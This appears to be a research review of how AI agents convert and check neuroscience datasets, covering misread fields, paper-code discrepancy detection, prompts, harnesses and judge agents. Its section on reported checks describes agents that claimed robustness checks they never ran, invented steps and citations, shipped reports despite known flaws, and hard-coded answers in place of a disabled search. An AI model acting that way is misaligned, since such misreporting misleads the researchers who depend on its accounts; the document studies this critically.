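The third and fifth steps are there because prose is less specific than code. Suppose the methods text reads "we normalised the firing rates" and the code divides each rate by the neuron's maximum. An agent that assumes "normalised" means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation will report a mismatch, although the sentence could describe either calculation. This mistake is much like guessing a field's contents from its name.

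False alarms in the other direction come from code that no paper needs to describe, such as the setup of the computing environment. Whether a detail is trivial depends on the paper. For example, storing a network's numbers in 8 bits is essential in a paper about compressing models, but not in most others.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on the 92 real discrepancies. The counts below are for GPT-5.4 and are calculated from their percentages. False alarms include trivial reports but exclude valid discrepancies that weren't on the list.

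| Method | Found, of 92 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 |
| One agent told to work in both directions | 59 | 11 |
| Several agents debating | 55 | 4 |
| Several agents working in both directions | 69 | 24 |
| Dude without the third step | 69 | 10 |
| Dude without filtering out trivial steps | 75 | 26 |
| Dude | 74 | 5 |

Compared with one agent, Dude raised recall (the share of known discrepancies found) from 58.7% to 80.4%. Precision, the share of counted reports that were correct, rose slightly from 91.5% to 93.7%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the number of discrepancies found rose from 48 to 69 and false alarms fell from nine to five. With GPT-5.4, the filter removed 21 false alarms and lost one real discrepancy. Dude used only 7% more tokens than the single agent.

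A single agent told to work in both directions found five more discrepancies and raised six more false alarms. Most of the improvement came from dividing the work among agents, perhaps because each had a narrow question to answer instead of a whole repository to search.

The 80% may be too high, because the real discrepancies come from public web pages and one of Dude's agents can search the web, so it may have found some of the answers there. The scores also aren't directly comparable with the earlier 46.7%, because a different model judged the matches. A second test, on 20 recent conference papers, is more reassuring. Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones, while the single agent reported 29 valid and three invalid. Nobody has a complete list of the discrepancies in those papers, so the test can't show how many both systems missed.

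### Reported checks that never ran

Agents also write their own methods text, which can describe work they never did. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of eight combinations of model and harness. Each of the 800 runs went from an open question to a written report.

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two historical texts to see how far each blamed environment or heredity. In its report, the agent claimed to have catalogued 30 passages about environment in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other as a "robustness check". The code instead listed ten features for environment and eleven for heredity, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the agent had typed in. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although the downloaded versions were cut off.

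A grading model gave this run full marks on every criterion. It didn't compare the report with the code, so it credited an invented check as if it were real.

Fei and colleagues had a judge agent go through the code, logs and reports of all 800 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs with each problem, for five of the eight models and for all eight combined.

| Model | Code departs from the described method | Claim can't be traced to the work | Invented step or citation |
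|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 49 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 46 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82 | 68 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 66 | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 66 | 66 |
| All eight | 72 | 61 | 39 |

These rates are probably too high. The judge was told to list 25 to 40 problems in most runs, and a program sent back analyses that listed too few, which would lead any judge to include borderline cases. The differences between models are more informative because the same demand applied to all of them. The rate of invented steps and citations ranges from 14% to 66% across models, while even the strongest models often describe a method that their code doesn't follow. The last column combines invented checks with invented references, so it doesn't measure how often agents report a check they never ran.

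Fei and colleagues argue that agents already have the abilities needed to catch such claims. The report and the evidence against it are in the same folder, but nothing requires the agent to compare them. This argument is convincing for some cases, where any current model could detect the mismatch. For example, one GPT-5 mini report gave the energy use of a slimmed-down network as 596 picojoules, while the agent's own results file listed 1,191.4, exactly the figure for the full network.

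The case for requiring a comparison is less convincing when the comparison is between a description and a program. A reported check that is missing from the code is a code omission. Most models find this type easiest to detect, but the best score on it in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test was only 70%. Requiring the comparison would therefore catch many invented checks but miss some. The agent would also have to act on what it found. In 82.5% of the runs, the judge concluded that the agent had identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the report without fixing it.

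Sometimes the code includes the method a paper describes, but the program doesn't run it. On a task about error correction in quantum computers, one agent wrote a real search procedure but turned it off by default, so the program wrote out a stored answer instead. A description of the search would match the code, and only a record of the run would show that the search hadn't taken place. Such records are often unavailable. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

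### What "check for consistency" asks of an agent

An agent told to check that a paper and its code agree has to search for problems nobody has described, which models can do only in part. A report of no problems is therefore weak evidence that the two agree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they disagree on some point. If a model that finds 46.7% of discrepancies and never raises a false alarm reports nothing, the chance of a disagreement falls only to 35% (0.533 ÷ 1.533). With Dude's recall of 80.4%, it falls to 16%.

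A narrower instruction should work better. "Compare `R` with the side of the first lick on error trials" specifies both sources and the test, so the agent only has to carry it out. But someone must already suspect `R` to write that instruction. Dude avoids this problem by listing every claim before checking each one, and an agent could do the same with the fields it plans to use.

The low scores don't excuse the copied `bp.R`. The models in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test had to compare a long text with a whole repository and couldn't compute anything, whereas the agents with the mouse data could load two fields and count how often they agreed. Limited skill could plausibly explain missing a subtle conflict between a paper and its code, but these agents didn't compare the two fields.

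Newer models may be better at the search. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested no Claude models, and their newest model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. Liu and colleagues included Claude 4.6 but couldn't afford to run every comparison on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither study covers GPT-5.6 or Opus 5, the models that mostly got the Allen sessions right.

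## Longer instructions, newer models and different harnesses

Zhang and Branson tested GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 in a wider comparison of ways to make agents more reliable. They varied the instructions, the model, the harness and the way agents loaded the data, and ran most combinations three times on each of the eight datasets.

They compared the results using a process score, the share of decisions that judge agents rated acceptable or better. Their reference solutions break down into 206 decisions, about 26 per dataset, such as which field supplies the lick direction or which neurons to keep. The judge agents, which are less reliable than people, compared each decision in a run with the reference.

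| Change | Effect on the process score |
|---|---|
| Prompt (longer or revised instructions) | significant improvement |
| Newer models | significant improvement |
| Terminus, a different harness | no significant effect with Opus, worse with GPT |
| Official data libraries made compulsory | no significant effect |

The best combination, Opus 5 with the revised prompt, averaged 91%. In the original runs, the two judges agreed that 298 of 1,236 decisions were mistakes, a score of about 76%. A human evaluator accepted 87% of the same decisions. The judges are evidently stricter than people, so the improvement is larger than the four-point difference between 91% and the human evaluator's 87%.

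### Fourteen steps and a worksheet

The long prompt is about 5,400 words. It opens with three rules: create a notes file before doing anything else, follow the steps in order, and match the paper's processing. In the first five steps, the agent sets up, reads the laboratory's code, explores the data, reads the paper and compares all three. It then plans the conversion, writes the script, tries it on two sessions, converts everything and reviews the result twice. Each step has conditions that the agent must meet before moving on.

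The agent also copies a worksheet into its notes. One table lists the numbers of neurons, mice and trials given in the paper and the sentence each number comes from. Another has the columns "Code says", "Data shows", "Paper says" and "Resolution". An agent that had compared `bp.R` with the lick times could have written "differs from the first lick on error trials" under "Data shows".

But that table is headed "Discrepancies Found", so it only has rows for problems the agent has already noticed. An agent that assumes `R` means the licked side sees no discrepancy and leaves the table empty. Another table in the worksheet has a row for every field the agent plans to use, with columns for the source, the destination, the transformation and the matching function in the laboratory's code, but none for the evidence of what the field means. A column for a second source would have prompted the agent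 to compare sources for every field, including the ones that looked obvious.

After the full conversion, the agent has to do five checks:

1. Read the output log and deal with every error and warning.
2. Test at least one neural, one input and one output value against the original files.
3. Compare each processing step with the laboratory's code.
4. Compare the totals and distributions with the paper.
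5. Look for edge cases, such as a trial lost at the end of a session.

If any check turns up a problem, the agent fixes it and repeats all five. The third check probably had the best chance of exposing a misread field, because code that uses a field correctly shows what the field means.

The instruction to match the paper could also cause mistakes. In the Zhong2025 dataset, mice run through a virtual corridor while a microscope records millions of neurons. The original researchers selected subsets of neurons for particular analyses, but a general-purpose conversion should keep them all. Codex's three original runs each applied a different selection and kept between 2.5% and 8.7% of the neurons in the reference. The human evaluator rated two of these choices "concerning" and one "incorrect". Still, the prompt included an instruction to use the "SAME" processing (in capitals) as the paper,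 and copying the paper's filters is a fair reading of that instruction.

### The short prompt also asked for checks

Zhang and Branson wrote a short prompt of about 1,500 words, and later revised both versions after seeing how the agents failed. The four prompts differ in several ways at once:

| | Original long | Original short | Revised long | Revised short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 steps and worksheet | yes | no | yes | no |
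| Request to invent sanity checks | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Request to compare statistics with the paper | yes | yes | yes | no |
| More explicit definitions of some variables | no | no | yes | yes |
| Explanation that experts' decisions are the standard | no | no | yes | yes |

The original short prompt also told agents to invent sanity checks and be critical of their results, so comparing it with the original long prompt tests the value of a detailed procedure and a worksheet. The two revised prompts differ in whether they request checks, but also in everything else the 14 steps contain.

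The revised long prompt has essentially the same checks as the original, but agents should now match the paper only "when applicable", and a different decision is acceptable if it is equally well justified. Zhang and Branson also defined some variables more precisely, for example by listing categories such as "no lick" and "not visible" or by giving the boundaries between categories. So if this revision raised the scores, the most likely reason is that the agents understood the task better.

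The clearer definitions seem to have worked. In the original runs on Hasnain2024 and Chen2024 (another dataset with mice that lick left or right), all 12 conversions had the wrong number of categories for at least one variable. They lacked the reference's category for missing data. With the newer models and revised prompt, two of 12 runs had the wrong number. The models had changed too, but it's hard to see how any model could have guessed that the reference had an extra category.

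Zhang and Branson knew which definitions to clarify because they had already studied the agents' mistakes on these eight datasets. A scientist with a new dataset doesn't have that information, so the same agent may score below 91% on it, even with an equally long prompt.

### Newer models fixed some mistakes and made others

The newer models ran only with the revised prompts, so a fair comparison is with older models on the same prompts. Zhang and Branson made that comparison on the five datasets whose instructions had changed substantially. The harnesses had also changed, with Claude Code going from version 2.1.81 to 2.1.278 and Codex from 0.116.0 to 0.155.1. Some of the improvement credited to the models could come from almost 200 releases of Claude Code.

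The average also doesn't show that some results improved while others got worse. On Zhong2025, GPT-5.6 stopped discarding neurons, and all three of its runs kept at least as many as the reference. Opus 4.6 had never had this problem, but two of Opus 5's three runs kept only 4.3% of the neurons. Whatever selection criteria they used, those two runs discarded as much data as the filters that the human evaluator had objected to in Codex's older runs.

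A study of software development gives better evidence that the model itself matters. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran ten models in the same harness on 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one, and the agent never learns whether that code was right. Opus 4.8 completed 39.2% of the chains, Opus 5 61.6% and Opus 5.5 66.7%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 completed 45.2% and GPT-6 Astra 53.2%. So a newer model can do much better with the same harness and instructions, although even the best one left a third of the chains with a failing test.

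Zhang and Branson also left the models' reasoning effort at its default. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts, and it can matter as much as a change of model. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse business data, Opus 5.5 gained 17 points when effort rose from low to medium, then 5.9 and 4.0 points from the next two increases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 14.9 and 11.5 points from those two increases. Taking more steps didn't have the same benefit. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 197 model calls per task, compared with 82 for Opus, but didn't score higher.

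### 91% of decisions, but 11 of 48 runs

The benchmark's automatic test is much stricter than the process score. To pass, a run must have the right files, format and variables. It must match the reference's number of mice exactly, and its numbers of sessions, trials, neurons and time steps per trial must be within 10% of the reference's. Every variable must also reach the minimum decoder accuracy. In the original evaluation, 11 of 48 runs passed, and with newer models and the revised prompt, 11 of 48 passed again.

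The newer runs passed most of the individual tests:

| Type of test | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Codex (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Files, format and variables | 107 of 117 | 112 of 117 |
| Dataset totals | 75 of 114 | 82 of 114 |
| Decoder accuracy | 75 of 93 | 49 of 93 |
| **Runs that passed everything** | **7 of 24** | **4 of 24** |

Part of the gap between 91% and 11 of 48 arises because a run is free of mistakes only if every decision in it is right. If an agent gets each of 26 decisions right 91% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 9% chance (0.91^26) of getting them all right. For half of its runs to be free of mistakes, it would need to get each decision right 97.4% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so more runs will be free of them than if they were independent, but a score of 91% still means an average of two or three flagged decisions per run.

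The rest of the gap exists because the two measures count different things, and the strict test can fail a sound conversion. On Zhong2025, two of Claude Code's original runs kept every neuron that the image-processing software had detected. The human evaluator rated this choice "ok", but the runs had 14.3% more neurons than the reference, above the 10% limit.

On Lee2025, a dataset of brain activity in mice exploring enclosures of different shapes, all six newer runs passed every check and every decoder test, and matched the reference's sessions, trials, mice and neurons. They failed only because their trials had too few time steps, between 4% and 33% of the reference's number. Since they had about the same number of trials, they must have used coarser time steps or kept less of each trial. Either could be reasonable for some purposes and harmful for others, but the strict test gives all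 six the same failing mark as a run with scrambled data.

The strict test can also pass a conversion with a serious mistake. In the Majnik2025 dataset, a camera films a mouse while a microscope records its neurons, and each microscope frame triggers one camera frame. In some sessions the camera missed a few frames. The dataset's instructions explain how to find the gaps, but Claude Code's second original run stretched the camera's measurements evenly over the whole session, so some of them no longer lined up with the neural activity. The human evaluator rated this "incorrect", but the run passed every automatic test, and its decoder score for the mouse's movement was 29% above the reference's.

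Newer models and better prompts may have helped even though both totals are 11. The newer runs mostly stopped failing over categories for missing data, but none matched the reference's time steps on Lee2025, as three of the original runs had. With only 48 runs in each group, random variation could also hide a real improvement of four or five passes. Likewise, in Zhang and Branson's comparison of prompts, models and harnesses, the automatic tests showed similar trends to the process scores, but the test results varied so much between datasets that only one difference was statistically significant.

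A scientist who wants to use the converted data needs the particular fields in their analysis to be right, and neither number quite measures that. In the 91%, a misread lick direction counts as much as a slow loop, because the judges also rate code efficiency. The strict test doesn't check what the labels mean.

### The run that stopped when its own check failed

The Opus 5 run on Sosa2024 that ended without a repair counts as failing every test. Its code had worked on the sample, which the prompt limits to two sessions, and the mismatch appeared only in the full dataset.

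This result scores worst among the 48 newer runs, but in practice it is safer than a copied `bp.R`. Whoever notices the missing file can ask the agent to continue, while a file with wrong labels looks finished. The run also shows that the instruction to write checks can work, although the agent didn't make the repair that the prompt called for after a failed check.

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents left alone submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When the researchers told agents after each failed request that verification had failed, and allowed one repair attempt, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points depending on the model.

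The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when they knew only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. The repairs also caused new failures. The share of chains in which a previously working test broke along the way rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

The Sosa2024 agent had more information than that, because it had written the check and diagnosed the problem. One more message sending it back might well have been enough, but the agents in Zhang and Branson's setup ran without supervision, so nobody was there to send it.

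### The harness mattered less than the model

Claude Code and Codex are harnesses built by the companies that make the models. Terminus is a simpler harness that gives a model little more than a terminal. If an agent misread fields because of the tools or hidden instructions in its usual harness, switching to Terminus might help. The switch made no significant difference for Opus, and GPT did worse.

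Zhang and Branson had to stop five of the GPT-5.4 runs in Terminus after long unproductive stretches that had nothing to do with understanding data. In some, the model issued no commands for over a thousand turns or left the terminal waiting for input. In another, a slow command ran for hours. They scored these runs on whatever the agent had produced by then.

GPT-5.6 had a different pattern. With the revised long prompt, its median run took 160 steps in Codex and only 68 in Terminus, so it may have skipped some of the work there. But Opus 5 also took fewer steps in Terminus (110 instead of 200) and didn't do significantly worse, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

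On other benchmarks, too, the choice of harness usually matters less than the choice of model. On *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks, Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6% in seven harnesses, while scores across models ranged from about 4% to about 50%. Gemini 4 Argon was one exception. It scored 31.1% in one harness and at least 38.4% in the other six, which suggests that a poor match between model and harness can lower scores substantially.

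*scBench-Long* (2026) is closer to the neuroscience benchmark because its agents analyse biological data from single cells. It has 21 tasks with three runs each. The table shows the number of successful runs, out of 63, in the harness made by the model's own company and in an independent harness called PI.

| Model | Claude Code or Codex | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 6 |
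| Opus 4.6 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 6 |

Here GPT-5.4 did better outside Codex, the opposite of what happened to GPT in Terminus. The numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that GPT models simply need their own harness. The problem in the neuroscience benchmark more likely came from combining these models with Terminus.

### Compulsory libraries did not help

Four of the eight datasets come with an official software library for loading them. The agents had these libraries and were told to study the laboratory's code, but they often read the raw files directly. That looks like a plausible cause of misread fields, so Zhang and Branson added a rule to the revised prompt requiring agents to use the library, and supplied its documentation.

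In 47 of 48 attempts, the agent loaded the data through the required library, although one of those attempts also included a fallback that read some tables directly. In the remaining attempt, the agent opened the library in a mode that used only local files, couldn't find the full table of trials and stopped without a solution. Neither the process score nor the results on the automatic tests improved significantly.

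This makes sense for the errors in the wheel and imaging data. The International Brain Laboratory's library loads `trials.choice` with the same +1 and −1 as the raw file. The Allen Institute's library still has separate ids for experiments and sessions, and an agent can loop over the wrong set. A library prevents mistakes in reading a file format, but these agents could already read the files. The Codex runs that got the wheel choices right had found the convention in a library's source code, which is different from calling the library to load the data.

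Hasnain2024 doesn't have a library, so the test couldn't show whether one would prevent the `bp.R` error. Zhang and Branson also found no clear sign that agents did better on datasets in more carefully designed formats.

### What the extra instructions cost

The long prompts roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models processed. These are medians per run:

| Models and prompt | Claude Code: tokens | Claude Code: steps | Codex: tokens | Codex: steps |
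|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, original short | 5.5 million | 130 | 13 million | 170 |
| Older models, original long | 12 million | 180 | 25 million | 340 |
| Newer models, revised short | 6.6 million | 110 | 6.4 million | 76 |
| Newer models, revised long | 19 million | 200 | 15 million | 160 |

The longer prompt accounts for only a small part of this increase. Twelve million tokens over 180 steps is about 67,000 per step, so the count must include everything the model rereads at each step. The additional 3,900 words are perhaps 5,000 tokens, or about 0.9 million over the whole run. Most of the increase comes from the additional steps and from the notes and results that accumulate in the model's context.

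The median Claude Code run with Opus 5 took 51 minutes with the long prompt and 25 with the short one. Another half-hour is trivial for a dataset that a laboratory will use for years if it prevents even one mislabelled field, but it may not prevent any. Having two judge agents grade a run against the reference added about 1.8 million tokens.

### No condition tested an instruction about names

Zhang and Branson set out to improve the conversions as a whole, and their comparison provides much less evidence about agents that trust a field's name. No two prompts differ only in whether they include an instruction to verify what each field means. Zhang and Branson also didn't publish a count of naming errors for the newer runs, so the higher process score could come entirely from better filtering, clearer categories or faster code.

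One indirect sign is that most of the newer runs appear to have combined the Allen imaging planes correctly. On Hasnain2024, a definition that lists "no lick" as a category may have helped by accident. `bp.R` holds only true or false, so an agent that needs a third category has to use another field, and the lick times are an obvious choice. But the agent could take only the missing responses from that field and still copy `bp.R` for the rest.

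A direct test would run the older models on Hasnain2024 with the original long prompt, adding one sentence to the prompt in half of the runs: "Before using a field, compare it with a second source that would disagree if you had misunderstood it." The test would count how many runs copy `bp.R`, as four of six did in the original evaluation. If the added sentence cut the error rate from two-thirds to one-sixth, about 15 runs with it and 15 without would usually be enough to detect the difference.

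Three runs per agent would not be enough, because the agents vary too much. For more than 20% of the decisions in the original evaluation, the rating changed by at least one grade across an agent's three attempts at the same dataset, and for about 5% it ranged from "match" to "incorrect". Claude Code used a median of 12 million tokens and 56 minutes per run, so 30 runs would take about 360 million tokens and 28 hours, or less time if they ran in parallel. A person or a short script could identify the copied field in each run.

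## Agents that review other agents' work

A short script can find a copied `bp.R` because someone already knows that this field is prone to errors. A scientist with a new dataset doesn't know which fields to suspect. Having a second agent review the first one's work can help, but only if the second agent questions what the first one assumed.

Zhang and Branson tested the idea on their 48 original conversions. Their judge agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, the same models that had written the conversions. For each run, a judge got the conversion script, the agent's notes and the full log, and rated every decision as incorrect, concerning, ok, matching the reference or better than the reference. Decisions rated incorrect or concerning count as mistakes.

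Each judge worked under two conditions. In both, it had the paper, the laboratory's code and the task. In the first, it also had the expert's reference solution and a document explaining the decisions behind it. The second condition is the realistic one, because nobody has an expert solution for a dataset that still needs converting.

### How many mistakes the judges caught

The first human evaluator marked 159 of the 1,236 decisions as mistakes. The table treats those ratings as correct and compares the other evaluators' ratings with them.

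| Rater | Had the reference | Mistakes caught, of 159 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | no | 45 | 87 | 28% | 34% |
| Codex | no | 89 | 234 | 56% | 28% |
| Claude | yes | 114 | 219 | 72% | 34% |
| Codex | yes | 137 | 332 | 86% | 29% |
| Second human | yes | 95 | 59 | 60% | 62% |

Without the reference, Claude caught 45 of the 159 mistakes (its recall), and 45 of its 132 flags were right (its precision).

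The average run had 3.3 mistakes. Without the reference, Claude found about one of them. Codex found nearly two, but it also raised about five false alarms per run.

Approval from these judges is only weak evidence that a decision is correct. Of the 1,104 decisions that Claude accepted without the reference, 114 (10.3%) were mistakes, compared with 12.9% of all decisions.

With the reference, both judges caught far more mistakes, but their precision hardly changed. Codex flagged 469 decisions, more than a third of the total, and only 137 were mistakes. Zhang and Branson found that the judges read the reference too literally and often marked solutions incorrect for superficial differences, even though the instructions defined "ok" as a different decision that was equally well justified.

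So the judges were useful only when they had the expert's solution, and a scientist who has that solution doesn't need the agent's conversion. The supervised condition makes sense for a benchmark, where one reference solution can be used to grade hundreds of runs. The process scores for the newer models come from this condition.

### The human raters also disagreed

The two human evaluators agreed on whether a decision was a mistake in 90% of cases. Because most decisions were fine, they would have agreed in about 78% of cases if each had marked the same number of mistakes at random. The second evaluator accepted 64 of the 159 decisions that the first had marked as mistakes, and marked 59 as mistakes that the first had accepted.

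On the full five-level scale, the two humans' ratings correlated at 0.607. The judges' ratings correlated with the humans' at 0.46 to 0.50 when the judges had the reference and at 0.18 to 0.29 when they didn't. The two judges with the reference correlated more strongly with each other (0.726) than with the humans, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the humans'.

The judges weren't fully consistent with themselves either. Zhang and Branson ran each judge five times on identical inputs for the six Allen2P conversions. The average correlation between repeats was 0.793 for Claude and 0.722 for Codex. Codex therefore agreed with Claude about as well as with itself, although the repeats cover only one dataset.

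Some of the false alarms may be real mistakes that the first evaluator missed. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human.

Both human evaluators are the paper's authors, and they rated the decisions while looking at their own reference. They didn't know which agent had produced each decision, so favouritism is unlikely, but outside experts might have accepted other choices. No one measured how many mistakes a person would catch without the reference, which would be the fair comparison for the unsupervised judges.

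The judge models are now old. Zhang and Branson also ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 as judges and released the models' verdicts, but didn't report how well those verdicts match the human ratings.

### A judge from another model family

People often have one company's model judge another's, because a model may favour work from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found such a preference in all four families it tested. A judge from another family might also have different blind spots. Zhang and Branson found no evidence that this improved the judging:

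| Judge | Had the reference | Caught in Claude Code's work, of 94 | Caught in Codex's work, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | no | 27 | 18 |
| Codex | no | 50 | 39 |
| Claude | yes | 74 | 40 |
| Codex | yes | 82 | 55 |

Codex flagged more mistakes than Claude did, both in Claude Code's work and in its own. In Claude Code's work, Codex caught 50 mistakes without the reference and Claude caught 27. Someone who tested only that work would mistakenly conclude that Codex caught more because it was an outside judge.

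Judges from different families still share many errors. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check product labels, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.31 independent votes, and two from different families to 1.49, a small improvement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

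The neuroscience judges show the same problem. Zhang and Branson combined the two supervised judges and flagged a decision only if both did. Claude had raised false alarms on 20% of the acceptable decisions and Codex on 31%. If these errors had been independent, both judges would have flagged about 67 acceptable decisions. They both flagged 191, and requiring them to agree raised precision only to 36%.

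### Why some reviewer agents do much better

Reviewer agents look far more capable in other tests from 2026. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that keeps a structured record of every query, result and code version. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and had an audit agent find the false ones. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, F1 (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.965 when the agent had the record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

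Without the reference, the judges in the neuroscience benchmark had F1 scores of 0.309 and 0.369. These scores aren't comparable to those from Queen and colleagues' test, partly because half of the claims in that test were false. An auditor that flagged everything would score 0.67 on that test and 0.23 on the neuroscience decisions.

The bigger difference is that an altered claim contradicts the record and a misread field doesn't. An agent can find an altered claim by looking up the original result. But if a field had been misread, an auditor that traced a claim about lick direction would find code that reads `bp.R`, a result calculated from it and a report that gives the result correctly. All three would match even though the labels were wrong. Queen and colleagues note that their test measures how well auditors find errors in research records, not scientific correctness.

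They also had eight people spend up to an hour looking for planted errors in a paper. For the four with an audit agent, 14 of 33 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 for the four who had only the paper and code. The group with the agent also had the saved research record, so the agent may not account for the whole difference.

Recomputing a result can catch more errors than having an agent read about it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) checked numbers that writing agents had put into papers. Recomputation caught 11 of 13 errors that a human checker had found, while an audit agent using Claude Sonnet caught two. But if a result is wrong because a field was misread, recomputing it with the same misreading would reproduce the error.

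An agent that repeatedly checks its own work can still produce wrong results that look normal. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 failed runs of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent with built-in verification. In 405 of them, the agent gave a wrong result that looked ordinary and reported no failure.

Judges can catch wrong interpretations when someone has given them the relevant expertise. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), an agent misread the direction of a coefficient and reported that a set of forecasts was well calibrated when they were systematically biased. The mistake is much like assuming that a steering value of +1 means a right turn. A human reviewer who didn't know the measure accepted the conclusion, but model graders caught the mistake in four cases. The graders had scoring guides written for the subject, so they are more like the judges that had the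 reference than those that didn't.

A scoring guide may also explain the good result in *MBABench* (2026), where a model judge of finance spreadsheets reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88 against 408 expert annotations. The neuroscience judges reached about 0.76 with the reference, and 0.60 and 0.67 without it. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), however, three model judges of multi-stage analysis reports agreed only moderately with experts and disagreed with one another.

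### Silent errors that only agents or only people noticed

Outside neuroscience, the closest test to the realistic condition comes from a statistics course. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of Claude Code review 72 student projects that modelled data such as disease outbreaks and stock prices. The agents could read and run the code but had no reference solution. About five students had also reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their comments.

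On average, each version found between 32% and 36% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. But the agents also found serious errors that those reviewers had missed. In one project, a variable called `H` should have counted the new infections in each reporting period, but the code set it to the number of people infected at that moment. The code ran without raising an error, but all four agents caught the mistake.

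In other cases, people noticed what a column really contained and the agents didn't. Human reviewers pointed out that some stock prices weren't adjusted for share splits, so a split would look like a crash, and questioned how a dataset defined a "free and fair" election. Such problems with the data's context made up 15 of the 271 problems that all four agents missed. Most of the rest concerned interpretation, argument and presentation.

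A reviewing agent could find the infection error in the code by comparing the variable with its role in the model, but it had to know something about the subject to question the stock prices or the election data.

These results are better evidence of what agents can find than of how often they are right. Lee and colleagues confirmed several of the agents' discoveries by hand but didn't measure how many of the other findings were false alarms.

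They also gave three of the agents a checklist for reviewing this kind of model. The share of human-raised problems the agents found didn't change significantly, but they noticed different problems. One agent with the checklist criticised the lack of a simpler comparison model in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, while the agent without it never did. In another project, only the agent without the checklist noticed that a model "with immigration" had almost certainly run without any. A checklist about what fields mean could likewise help a judge find misread fields, but might make it overlook other mistakes.

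### Where a person should look

Zhang and Branson recommend that scientists review agents' work themselves, concentrating on the steps where agents are likely to go wrong. In their benchmark, those steps included choosing which neurons and trials to keep, deciding how finely to divide time, doing multi-stage calculations and interpreting fields. In one Allen2P run, for example, Claude Code averaged neural activity over 750 milliseconds. This removed much of the detail but raised the decoder's accuracy on four of five variables, so a person would have to check the choice itself, not just the accuracy.

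They also conclude that the unsupervised judges were of little use even as an aid, which seems slightly too harsh for Codex. Without the reference, Codex flagged 323 decisions, and 89 were mistakes. Checking 323 decisions at random would be expected to find about 42. Codex raised about seven flags per run, with a median judging time of four minutes, so it could reasonably help someone decide what to check first. That person would still need to check the decisions Codex accepted, because those contained 70 mistakes, about one and a half per run.

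Disagreement between judges is also a useful sign of possible errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert checked 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. The error rate was 27.3% for claims that a second judge disputed and 2.2% for randomly selected claims. The expert found only five errors in total, and answering medical questions is a different task from converting data, but the gap is large enough to make it sensible to check disputed claims first.

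Someone also has to make sure the review happens. Marginally Interesting's *Coding Agents doing Science... not well* describes adding a second agent to challenge a coding agent's results and suggest other explanations. The reviewer gave good results, but the writer still had to watch the coding agent or start the reviewer by hand.

To catch a misread field, a human reviewer needs the result of a check that could have contradicted the agent's interpretation, such as the comparison of `bp.R` with the licks on error trials. The agent's own note of what the field means won't help the reviewer find the mistake.

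## Tools that read a column's meaning from its values, and better documentation

One way to stop a column's name from misleading an agent is to infer the column's meaning without using the name. A program first profiles each column, recording the range of its values, the number of distinct values, the patterns they follow and how they relate to other columns. A language model then infers the column's meaning from this profile.

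Profiling the table would have helped with the Allen imaging data. It would have shown that `ophys_experiment_id` is different in every row while `ophys_session_id` repeats, giving an agent a reason to check what rows with the same session ID have in common.

### How Rosetta profiles a column

Helwig built a tool called Rosetta for company databases with cryptic column names and little documentation. It works in four steps:

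1. Code samples up to 5,000 values and records their lengths, characters, range, median and number of distinct values. It also looks for likely missing-value codes and for values that count up by one, as row numbers do.
2. The code compares the values with about 26 known patterns, such as dates, email addresses and payment card numbers. Six of the patterns have a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors.
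3. If no pattern fits, a language model proposes a type and a rule for what such values look like. Rosetta accepts the proposal only if at least 90% of the sampled values obey the rule.
4. A language model writes a description from this evidence, and Rosetta stores it with a confidence score.

The type of evidence limits the score:

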